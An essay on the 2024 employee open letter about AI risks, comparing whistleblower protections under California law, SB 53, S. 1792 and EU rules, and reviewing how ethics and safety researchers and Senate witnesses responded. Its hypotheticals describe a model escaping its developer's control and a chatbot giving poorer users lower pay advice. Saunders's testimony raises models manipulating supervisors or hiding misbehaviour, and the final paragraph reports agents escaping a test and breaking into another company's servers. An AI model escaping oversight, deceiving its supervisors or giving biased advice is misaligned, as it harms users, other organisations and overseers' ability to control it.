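SB 53 gives her a better chance. She probably counts as a covered employee because her job is containing models, and a model escaping its developer's control is one of the listed dangers. But if she foresees only a break-in at another technology company, she will struggle to show a risk to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage. If she thinks there is a 2% chance that the model will do $5 billion of damage, the amount is large enough, but the law doesn't specify how likely a harm must be for the risk to be "material".

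She may do better by checking what her company has promised. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to address the risk that a model will get around oversight during internal use. If the company committed in its framework to fixing known weaknesses before running such a test, and her manager ignored that, she can report a breach of the law without estimating the damage. A breach would be harder to show if the framework were vaguer, so companies have an incentive to promise little.

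S. 1792 would protect her best. The danger is specific because she can name the environment, the model and the weakness, and her manager's decision to continue is a failure to respond. She would need to reasonably believe that the escape threatened public safety or national security, and an uncontrolled cyberattack could easily do that. The bill would protect her much less if she only believed that a future model might escape.

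### A model that deepens inequality

Now suppose an analyst at the same company finds that its chatbot, when helping people negotiate their pay, recommends lower demands to users who mention growing up poor than to others with the same qualifications. The chatbot advises ten million such users, who lose an average of $300 a year each, or $3 billion in total. The main federal discrimination laws do not cover family income, so assume the company has broken no law. Her managers decide that a correction can wait.

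Section 1102.5 would not protect her report to a government agency, because she has no violation to disclose. That would change if the company had advertised the chatbot as equally fair to everyone, since she could then report that the company had made a misleading statement to consumers.

SB 53 gives her no additional protection. The loss is three times the law's monetary threshold, but it comes from millions of separate conversations rather than a single incident, and lost wages are hardly property damage. The model also hasn't escaped, committed a crime or helped to make a weapon. S. 1792 probably wouldn't protect her either, because lower pay is not a danger to public safety, public health or national security in the usual sense. She would have a much better case under the bill if the chatbot gave poorer users worse medical advice, because she could argue that it endangered public health.

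| Report to the government | California in June 2024 | California with SB 53 | S. 1792, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model could escape and cause a disaster | Not protected | Protected for covered employees | Protected if the danger is specific and the company neglects it |
| A model could escape and do limited damage | Not protected | Protected if the company is breaking its own framework | Protected if public safety or national security is at risk |
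| A model discriminates illegally | Protected | Protected | Protected if it breaks federal law |
| A model lawfully deepens inequality | Not protected | Not protected | Probably not protected |

The letter's risks range from inequality to loss of control. In 2024, the law better protected people who reported present harms, because legislators had already regulated discrimination, fraud and privacy. No rules specifically addressed loss of control, so an employee who feared it had little law to cite. SB 53 and S. 1792 mainly help employees like this one. They don't cover an analyst whose company does widespread but lawful harm, and many of the injustices that AI ethics researchers study are lawful.

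An analyst in the European Union, where the Whistleblower Directive now covers breaches of the AI Act, might have a stronger claim. The act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including serious effects on safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The engineer could argue that her company had neglected the risk of escape. The analyst could argue that her company had neglected a large effect on society, but this would be harder, because the act ties systemic risks to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a weaker chatbot might give equally biased advice. LawAI notes that the directive, unlike SB 53, can also protect a whistleblower's relatives from retaliation, which matters because couples often both work for AI companies. But the protection comes from European employment law, so it would rarely help someone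 who works in San Francisco under a Californian contract.

### How far the letter influenced these laws

The open letter's link to Grassley's bill is the best documented. His August 2024 letter to Altman cites the open letter by name and date among the reasons for his concern. When he introduced S. 1792 nine months later, his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* gave the letter to Altman as background to the bill. He therefore knew the signatories' argument when he introduced the bill, which fills the gap they identified.

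He might still have acted without them. His letter to Altman opens with the complaint to the SEC and gives it more space, and he had been criticising restrictive nondisclosure agreements for over a decade. Bullock and Arnold trace the bill mainly to the controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements, which began before the open letter. The complaint may also have been unrelated to the open letter. The whistleblowers filed it in the same month, but they were anonymous, and it isn't publicly known whether any of them had signed the open letter.

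Warren and Trahan relied on press coverage of the letter and wrongly attributed to it the statement that the group had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". Campaigners used the letter more directly. The National Law Review's *An AI Whistleblower Bill is Urgently Needed* (2025), published six days before Grassley introduced S. 1792, begins with the thirteen signatories and presents their experience as a reason for Congress to act.

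Much less evidence connects the letter with SB 53. The law's findings credit the governor's expert group and mention neither the letter nor OpenAI's exit agreements. Wiener had introduced its predecessor, SB 1047, in February 2024, four months before the letter. According to a summary on LegiPlex, a later version of that bill would have protected employees who reported an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", even if no law had been broken. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The letter may have made such a clause easier to defend, but SB 53 descends most clearly from Wiener's earlier bill.

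## How AI ethics and AI safety audiences received the letter

The signatories hoped to win over people who had spent the previous year arguing with each other. In the statement that Mowshowitz reproduced, Jacob Hilton said he had in mind "the FAccT, open source and catastrophic risk communities", along with employees of AI companies. He did not think the problem was specific to "any one flavor of risk or harm".

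These groups want different information from the companies. Researchers in the FAccT community, who study fairness and accountability, might ask how a company tested a model for discrimination and what it did about the results. Safety researchers might ask the same about tests for dangerous abilities. Open-source developers, who publish software or models for anyone to inspect and change, object to much of the companies' secrecy. Often only employees know the answers, so Hilton could reasonably expect all three groups to support employees who want to talk.

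Daniel Ziegler similarly told the Associated Press that the group cared about fairness, misuse, lost jobs and manipulation as well as catastrophes. He had good reason to stress this, because several signatories had ties to effective altruism, a movement that critics accuse of promoting doomsday scenarios.

### "We are not the first"

The signatories wrote that they feared retaliation because of "the history of such cases across the industry". They added, "We are not the first to encounter or speak about these issues." They didn't name any cases, but the two best-known in AI research had happened at Google and involved AI ethics researchers.

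Margaret Mitchell joined Google in 2016, founded its Ethical AI team and hired Timnit Gebru to lead it with her. In *Written Testimony*, Mitchell (2024) recalled that executives had supported the team, but that promotions and pay rises rewarded staff for launching products, while thinking carefully about what might go wrong did little for their careers.

In December 2020 Gebru said Google had fired her after she questioned its commitment to diversity in an email to colleagues. Google said it had accepted her resignation. They had also clashed over the paper on the dangers of large language models, which Google wanted her to withdraw or publish without the names of Google employees. By 4 December more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google employees, had signed a letter supporting her, according to Fortune (2020). They also asked Google to strengthen its commitment to research integrity.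 Google dismissed Mitchell in 2021 after she raised concerns about diversity and censorship. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies.

The 2024 signatories had much in common with Gebru and Mitchell. The paper described the risks of a lawful technology, so a law protecting people who report crimes would have given its authors little protection. The reason Google gave for firing Mitchell also resembles those OpenAI later gave for firing Leopold Aschenbrenner and, in 2026, three more safety researchers. Each time, the company said a critic had broken its security or information rules, and outsiders could not see enough of the evidence to judge the claim.

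Newton saw OpenAI repeating a pattern from Meta, Google and Twitter. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards and prioritizes their work for a while. Executives then lose interest, commercial pressure takes over and the team's funding shrinks. When some of its members complain in public, the company dissolves the team and announces that safety is now everyone's responsibility. Newton's examples were Frances Haugen at Meta and Gebru at Google.

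Hilton also acknowledged this history, writing that the group was following "in the footsteps of many others" and directing employees to The Signals Network and the Tech Worker Handbook, a guide for people thinking of speaking out. But the letter mentions its predecessors in one sentence, without naming any. Gebru and Mitchell had complained a year earlier about how the Future of Life Institute's letter used their work, so naming them would have been an easy way to show ethics researchers that the signatories knew whose experience they were drawing on.

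### Two responses from people who study present harms

Mitchell, who by then worked for Hugging Face, told Ars Technica, "I appreciate and agree with this letter", but called for significant changes to laws that favour large corporations over "workers doing the right thing". Creative Collaboration's *Ex-OpenAI staff call for “right to warn” about AI risks without retaliation* (2024) reprints the Ars Technica article.

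The signatories complained that whistleblower law covers too few subjects, but she went further and argued that it often fails the people it does cover. She said that in theory a company can't legally retaliate, but "in practice, it seems that you can". A fired employee has to prove retaliation while going without a salary, against a company with "an army of lawyers".

Suppose a company fires a researcher, citing poor performance, a month after she reports a crime. The law protects her, and her lawyer puts her chance of winning at 60%. She may still have to live on her savings for two years before a court decides, and she could get nothing. The company can treat the case as an ordinary business expense. Extending the law to dangers that aren't illegal would let more people sue, but they would face the same financial strain and risk. California's SB 53 helps somewhat by shifting part of the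 burden of proof to the company.

Lawyers who represent whistleblowers were also sympathetic. Dana Gold of the Government Accountability Project, which defends whistleblowers in many industries, told TechTarget that the public should be "very grateful" to the AI employees. She feared that it would take a catastrophe to bring stronger protection for technology workers.

Kristian Hammond, a computer science professor at Northwestern University, was disappointed. He wrote in *The Open Letter* that he had expected a warning about bias, misinformation and loss of control, but found a letter about regulations and nondisclosure agreements by people who were "worried about a piece of paper they signed". He accepted that legal protection was necessary, but said he would have been more moved if the signatories had first stood up for their beliefs themselves.

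Hammond is right that readers learn almost nothing about bias or misinformation from the letter. The signatories describe each risk in a few words and leave the details to the notes, and none of the four principles would require a company to reduce any of these harms. But the signatories were trying to explain why insiders could not say more, and a longer list of dangers would have added little because the nine notes already cite companies, governments and experts who had described them.

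Hammond's argument about courage is weaker. He asked what the signatories had to lose and answered that smart people could always write books. Daniel Kokotajlo had already been willing to give up about 85% of his family's net worth, and seven of the thirteen had signed their names. Writing a book doesn't release anyone from a confidentiality agreement either. After Sarah Wynn-Williams wrote one about Meta, the company obtained an order that stopped her from promoting it. Hammond also described the signatories as former OpenAI employees, overlooking the four who still worked there and had salaries to lose.

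Mitchell and Hammond agreed that bias is a serious danger, but they disagreed about how much an employee loses by speaking out. Mitchell, who had lost her job at Google, thought the loss was much greater. She said that anyone who seeks justice against a large company has to give up "your career and your psychological health".

They are only two people, and Hammond fits the ethics camp loosely, since he counted loss of control among the "real dangers" and directs a centre for the safety of machine intelligence. Gebru does not appear to have commented publicly on the letter, but that doesn't suggest she disapproved of it.

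### A warmer welcome from AI safety, with one exception

Mowshowitz, a safety-minded commentator, collected posts about the letter, and most of the safety researchers and commentators he quoted were pleased. Tolga Bilge called it "remarkable" that four current OpenAI employees had signed, and took this as a sign of continuing dissent inside the company. Amanda Askell of Anthropic praised her employer's anonymous hotline for concerns about its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz chose which posts to reproduce, so his collection is a better guide to the arguments people made than to how many held each view.

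Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety group Palisade Research, found the letter "heartening". He had been frustrated in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and almost nobody would explain why. At the time he attributed the silence mainly to social pressure, but he now thought OpenAI's agreements with departing employees had mattered even more.

This can only be part of the explanation. The exit agreements bound people who had already left, but many who knew about the crisis were current employees or board members. Ten months later, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, still told senators that she could answer only as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed. Ordinary confidentiality obligations probably kept more people quiet that November than the promise not to disparage the company, and OpenAI did not end those obligations when it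 withdrew the exit terms.

The angriest response came from Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who also cared about the risks of AGI. He objected to how the fourth principle treated confidential disclosure.

### Newton's Rorschach test

Newton predicted on the day of publication that the letter would be "a Rorschach test". Readers who feared that AI might wipe out humanity would welcome evidence that some insiders took the danger seriously, while others would see "AI doomers" once again predicting disaster without compelling evidence.

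The commentators who gave their names don't fit this prediction very well:

| | View of AI risk | Response to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Ladish | Works on AI safety | Welcomed it |
| Achiam | Cares about risks from AGI | Called it a serious error |
| Mitchell | Studies present harms and is sceptical of AGI | Agreed with it |
| Hammond | Worries about bias, misinformation and loss of control | Was disappointed |
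| Newton | Sympathetic to early warnings but finding the safety debate "a bit tedious" | Wanted more facts, but thought employees should be able to speak |

Only Ladish responded as Newton would have predicted from a person's opinion of AI safety. Mitchell's and Achiam's experience at work seems to explain their responses better. Mitchell had lost her job at a large AI company, and Achiam worked for one whose leaders, he said, had always tolerated public warnings. People who publish an opinion about an open letter have usually thought about it more than most, so Newton may have been right about ordinary readers, whom nobody seems to have surveyed.

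Newton's own response was more mixed than his prediction. He wrote that the harms from language models over the past year had been "funnier than they have been terrifying", although he acknowledged plenty of harmful misuse, particularly deepfakes in elections and schools. He preferred the 165-page paper that Aschenbrenner published the same day, because it at least set out how AI might become far more capable than people and what could go wrong. But he concluded that AI company employees who took these dangers seriously needed to be able to speak openly about what they saw.

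### The one specific allegation

Newton counted only one specific allegation, Kokotajlo's story about Bing, and wrote before Microsoft withdrew its denial. The company's second statement, which Roose added to his report, makes it possible to check the allegation point by point:

| Kokotajlo's claim | Microsoft's first answer | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bing's tests in India in 2022 used an unreleased version of GPT-4 | The tests used no OpenAI model | Microsoft confirmed that they used an early version of the model that became GPT-4 |
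| The joint deployment safety board had not approved them | A predecessor of the board approved the first release, in early 2023 | Microsoft confirmed that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand |
| The board learned of the tests and did not stop a wider release | None reported | Microsoft said the tests received approval later |

Kokotajlo was right on the two points Microsoft had denied, although he had heard about the missing approval secondhand. He said the board found out from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users.

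Some of this was already public. In February 2023, Semafor had criticised Microsoft for not initially disclosing that it had tested the chatbot in India, or what it might have learned from users there. Semafor judged the company against its own responsible AI principles, which include transparency. Kokotajlo added that the chatbot ran on an unreleased OpenAI model and that the companies had skipped their own safety review. Outsiders could learn from users' complaints that a chatbot was behaving badly, but they could not learn from those complaints that a committee had never approved it.

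Two later accounts support Kokotajlo. Toner told the Senate that Microsoft had released GPT-4 to "tens of thousands of users in India" without the board's approval. Microsoft had called the test "small", and both descriptions could be fair because the search engine has a worldwide audience. Toner relied partly on press reports, so her testimony is not fully independent of Kokotajlo's.

The second account comes from an April 2026 *New Yorker* article quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. An employee pulled the OpenAI director Tasha McCauley aside as she was leaving a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Hilton, who worked at OpenAI at the time, told the magazine that the incident "was kind of completely ignored".

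McCauley's story supports the second principle better than anything in the letter does. The directors were responsible for overseeing Altman but depended on him for information. One of them heard about a missed safety review only because an employee happened to speak to her at the door, a conversation that a channel to the board would have made unnecessary.

The complaint about missing facts is only partly justified. Kokotajlo's allegation was specific and important enough for Microsoft to deny it, and most of it turned out to be true. However, it concerned a single incident about eighteen months old, and he said the tests had hurt nobody. One broken procedure doesn't establish his claim to Roose that OpenAI was "recklessly racing". He also made the allegation to a newspaper, and the letter itself contained no facts about the conduct of any particular company.

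The example could have interested both communities that Hilton wanted to reach. Ethics researchers might ask about consent and accountability, because the chatbot behaved strangely towards people in India who hadn't been told which model they were testing. Safety researchers would worry that two companies set up a safety check for new models and then ignored it.

### Mitchell and Saunders at the Senate

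On 17 September 2024, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal held a hearing on insiders' views on AI oversight. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists four witnesses. William Saunders and Toner both came from OpenAI and worried about very advanced systems. Mitchell had spent years working on bias and documentation at Google, and David Evan Harris had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Meta.

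Saunders, Harris and Mitchell described their former workplaces in similar terms. In *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), Saunders said that OpenAI's superalignment team "no longer exists", and Harris said the same of the two teams he had worked on at Meta. Harris recalled an acquaintance who avoided such teams because their best result is that nothing happens, which is hard to put in a performance review. Mitchell said that companies do not promote people for "the bad headlines that never exist", so few people who do this work rise high enough to change how a company works. Saunders said OpenAI often chose a release date first and then decided how much safety work would fit.

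Blumenthal read out Jan Leike's criticism of OpenAI, the company he had just left, and asked the witnesses whether they agreed. Mitchell did. She said technology companies like having responsible AI teams so that they "can tell senators that they have them", but usually leave those teams out of the room when making critical decisions. Achiam had warned that product staff would stop inviting safety researchers to meetings if those researchers threatened to go public, but if Mitchell is right, many of them already have little access.

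Both Mitchell and Saunders asked for stronger protection for whistleblowers, but they emphasised different problems:

| | Saunders | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|
| What employees could report | Suspected harm or risk to society, even if no law has been broken | Harmful development practices, false public statements, and risky systems built without enough transparency |
| Who would receive it | A government contact with relevant expertise and some power to act | A government-supported body, which could also answer hypothetical questions |
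| Main obstacle | Restrictive agreements, and laws that cover only illegal acts | Companies can easily disguise retaliation, and employees can't afford to fight it |
| What companies would do | Follow the letter's four principles, which he attached to his testimony | Explain whistleblowing to new staff, with clear support from the top |

Saunders asked for "a clear point of contact" and said employees don't know which part of the government understands their problem. Mitchell wanted employees to have help before they decide whether to report anything. In her ethics work, she had tried to learn when whistleblowing would break a nondisclosure agreement, and had to teach herself. She imagined an agency that employees could call to ask hypothetically what to do about a problem.

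Mitchell was also more pessimistic about the law. She wrote that most American employees work "at will", so a company can dismiss them for almost any reason and deny that it is retaliating, which made existing protections "virtually meaningless, as far as I can understand". That is too strong as a general statement, since some whistleblowers do win their cases, but it is a good reason to doubt that a longer list of protected subjects, Saunders's main request, would be enough.

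The two proposals complement each other. An engineer who fears that a model could escape and an analyst who thinks her company has misled the public about bias would both need someone to call, a protected right to report, and a realistic chance of keeping their jobs. Toner linked the proposals when she said that the need for whistleblower protection "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules".

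Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an account of the hearing by someone who attended, put whistleblower protection first among three recommendations the witnesses kept returning to. The other two were research and training, and independent oversight with standard reporting. The writer had worked on whistleblower protection before and was probably listening for it, but the transcript supports the account. When Blumenthal asked about whistleblower protection, three of the four witnesses answered, and none of those three objected.

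The hearing's most direct disagreement was between Harris and Mitchell, the two witnesses who worked on present harms. Stanford researchers had found images of child sexual abuse in the training data for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Harris criticised Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer, for continuing to host versions of the model, and argued that AI laws should not exempt models that anyone can download. Mitchell, testifying in a personal capacity, said she had not known about this and wanted to follow it up. She defended a range of options between fully open and fully closed, such as requiring people to identify themselves or complete training before downloading a model.

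Hilton hoped for support from open-source developers, but a developer may agree that OpenAI's employees should be free to speak and still fear that lawmakers will use what those employees say to restrict the publication of models.

### A letter about control of OpenAI

In April 2025, former OpenAI employees and outside experts wrote another open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from restructuring in a way that would take control away from its nonprofit. Lawrence Lessig filed a separate court brief that month for twelve former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit.

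The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who had endorsed the 2024 letter, and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. People can oppose the same change of control for very different reasons. Someone who fears extinction may want a nonprofit board that can halt a dangerous project, while someone who worries about inequality may want the profits to reach the public.

OpenAI went ahead with a restructuring that October, and its nonprofit now owns 26% of the company, according to the *New Yorker*. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so it is doubtful that the nonprofit has much independent control.

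### Where the agreement ends

Saunders told the senators that he and the other witnesses might "have different specific concerns" but could find common ground in addressing them. Harris, a sociologist by training, said Russell had invited him to conferences full of people trying to stop AI from eliminating humanity. He had struggled to decide what he thought of their fears, but found almost no disagreement when they discussed policy. They all wanted licensing, registration and liability for AI companies, and many shared his interest in labelling AI-generated content.

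Mitchell wrote much the same. She acknowledged "a divide" over whether to put present harms or long-term existential risk first, but thought that "the solutions are largely the same". Her main solution was to study how training data affects what a model does. If the data contains discriminatory opinions or instructions for hacking, developers can expect the model to reproduce them, and can change the data before training. She applied this to extreme dangers too, arguing that a model is most likely to activate weapons while lying about it if its training data contained something similar.

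This would not have satisfied Saunders, who was worried about systems that "find novel ways to manipulate their supervisors" or hide their misbehaviour until a company releases them. Developers can't remove examples of a trick from the training data if nobody has thought of it yet. A model might also learn to deceive people because training rewards deception, even if its data contained few examples of it. Mitchell noted that researchers disagree about whether models can produce something with no counterpart in their data. Better records of training data would help both of them, but Saunders would still want methods for supervising systems cleverer than their supervisors.

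They also disagreed about whether companies should be trying to build AGI. Saunders thought there was at least a 10% chance of a catastrophically dangerous system within about three years, and wanted companies and governments to prepare for it. Mitchell said she did not know what it would mean for an AI system to have human-level intelligence. She suggested the pursuit of AGI "might be inherently problematic", and preferred models built for particular tasks, which people can test more thoroughly and control more easily. Harris told Blumenthal that the date of AGI might not matter much to him, since the same laws were needed in any case.

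People can set these disagreements aside when they ask companies not to punish employees, but not when they design the independent body in the second principle, because the signatories asked only for "relevant expertise" without saying in what. Suppose the body receives 50 reports in a year and can investigate only ten. Thirty concern bias, privacy or misleading claims, and 20 concern weak security or dangerous abilities. Specialists in discrimination might choose mostly from the first group because those problems are already harming people, while specialists in loss of control might choose mostly from the second because a single failure could be far worse. Both could defend their choice, but either way many employees would take a risk to report problems that nobody investigates.

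A fixed division, such as five investigations for each kind of harm, would be crude but would keep both groups involved. The body could also take urgent cases first. Legislators faced a similar choice with SB 53, which gives warnings about lawful dangers special protection only when the risks are catastrophic. Mitchell could support the letter and still find that the resulting law does little for a colleague who studies bias.

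Some events would concern both groups. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, where Mitchell was working when she testified. Safety researchers had long warned that AI systems might escape human control, and this escape did immediate damage to another company. Both groups would have had good reason to listen to an employee who had reported the weakness beforehand.
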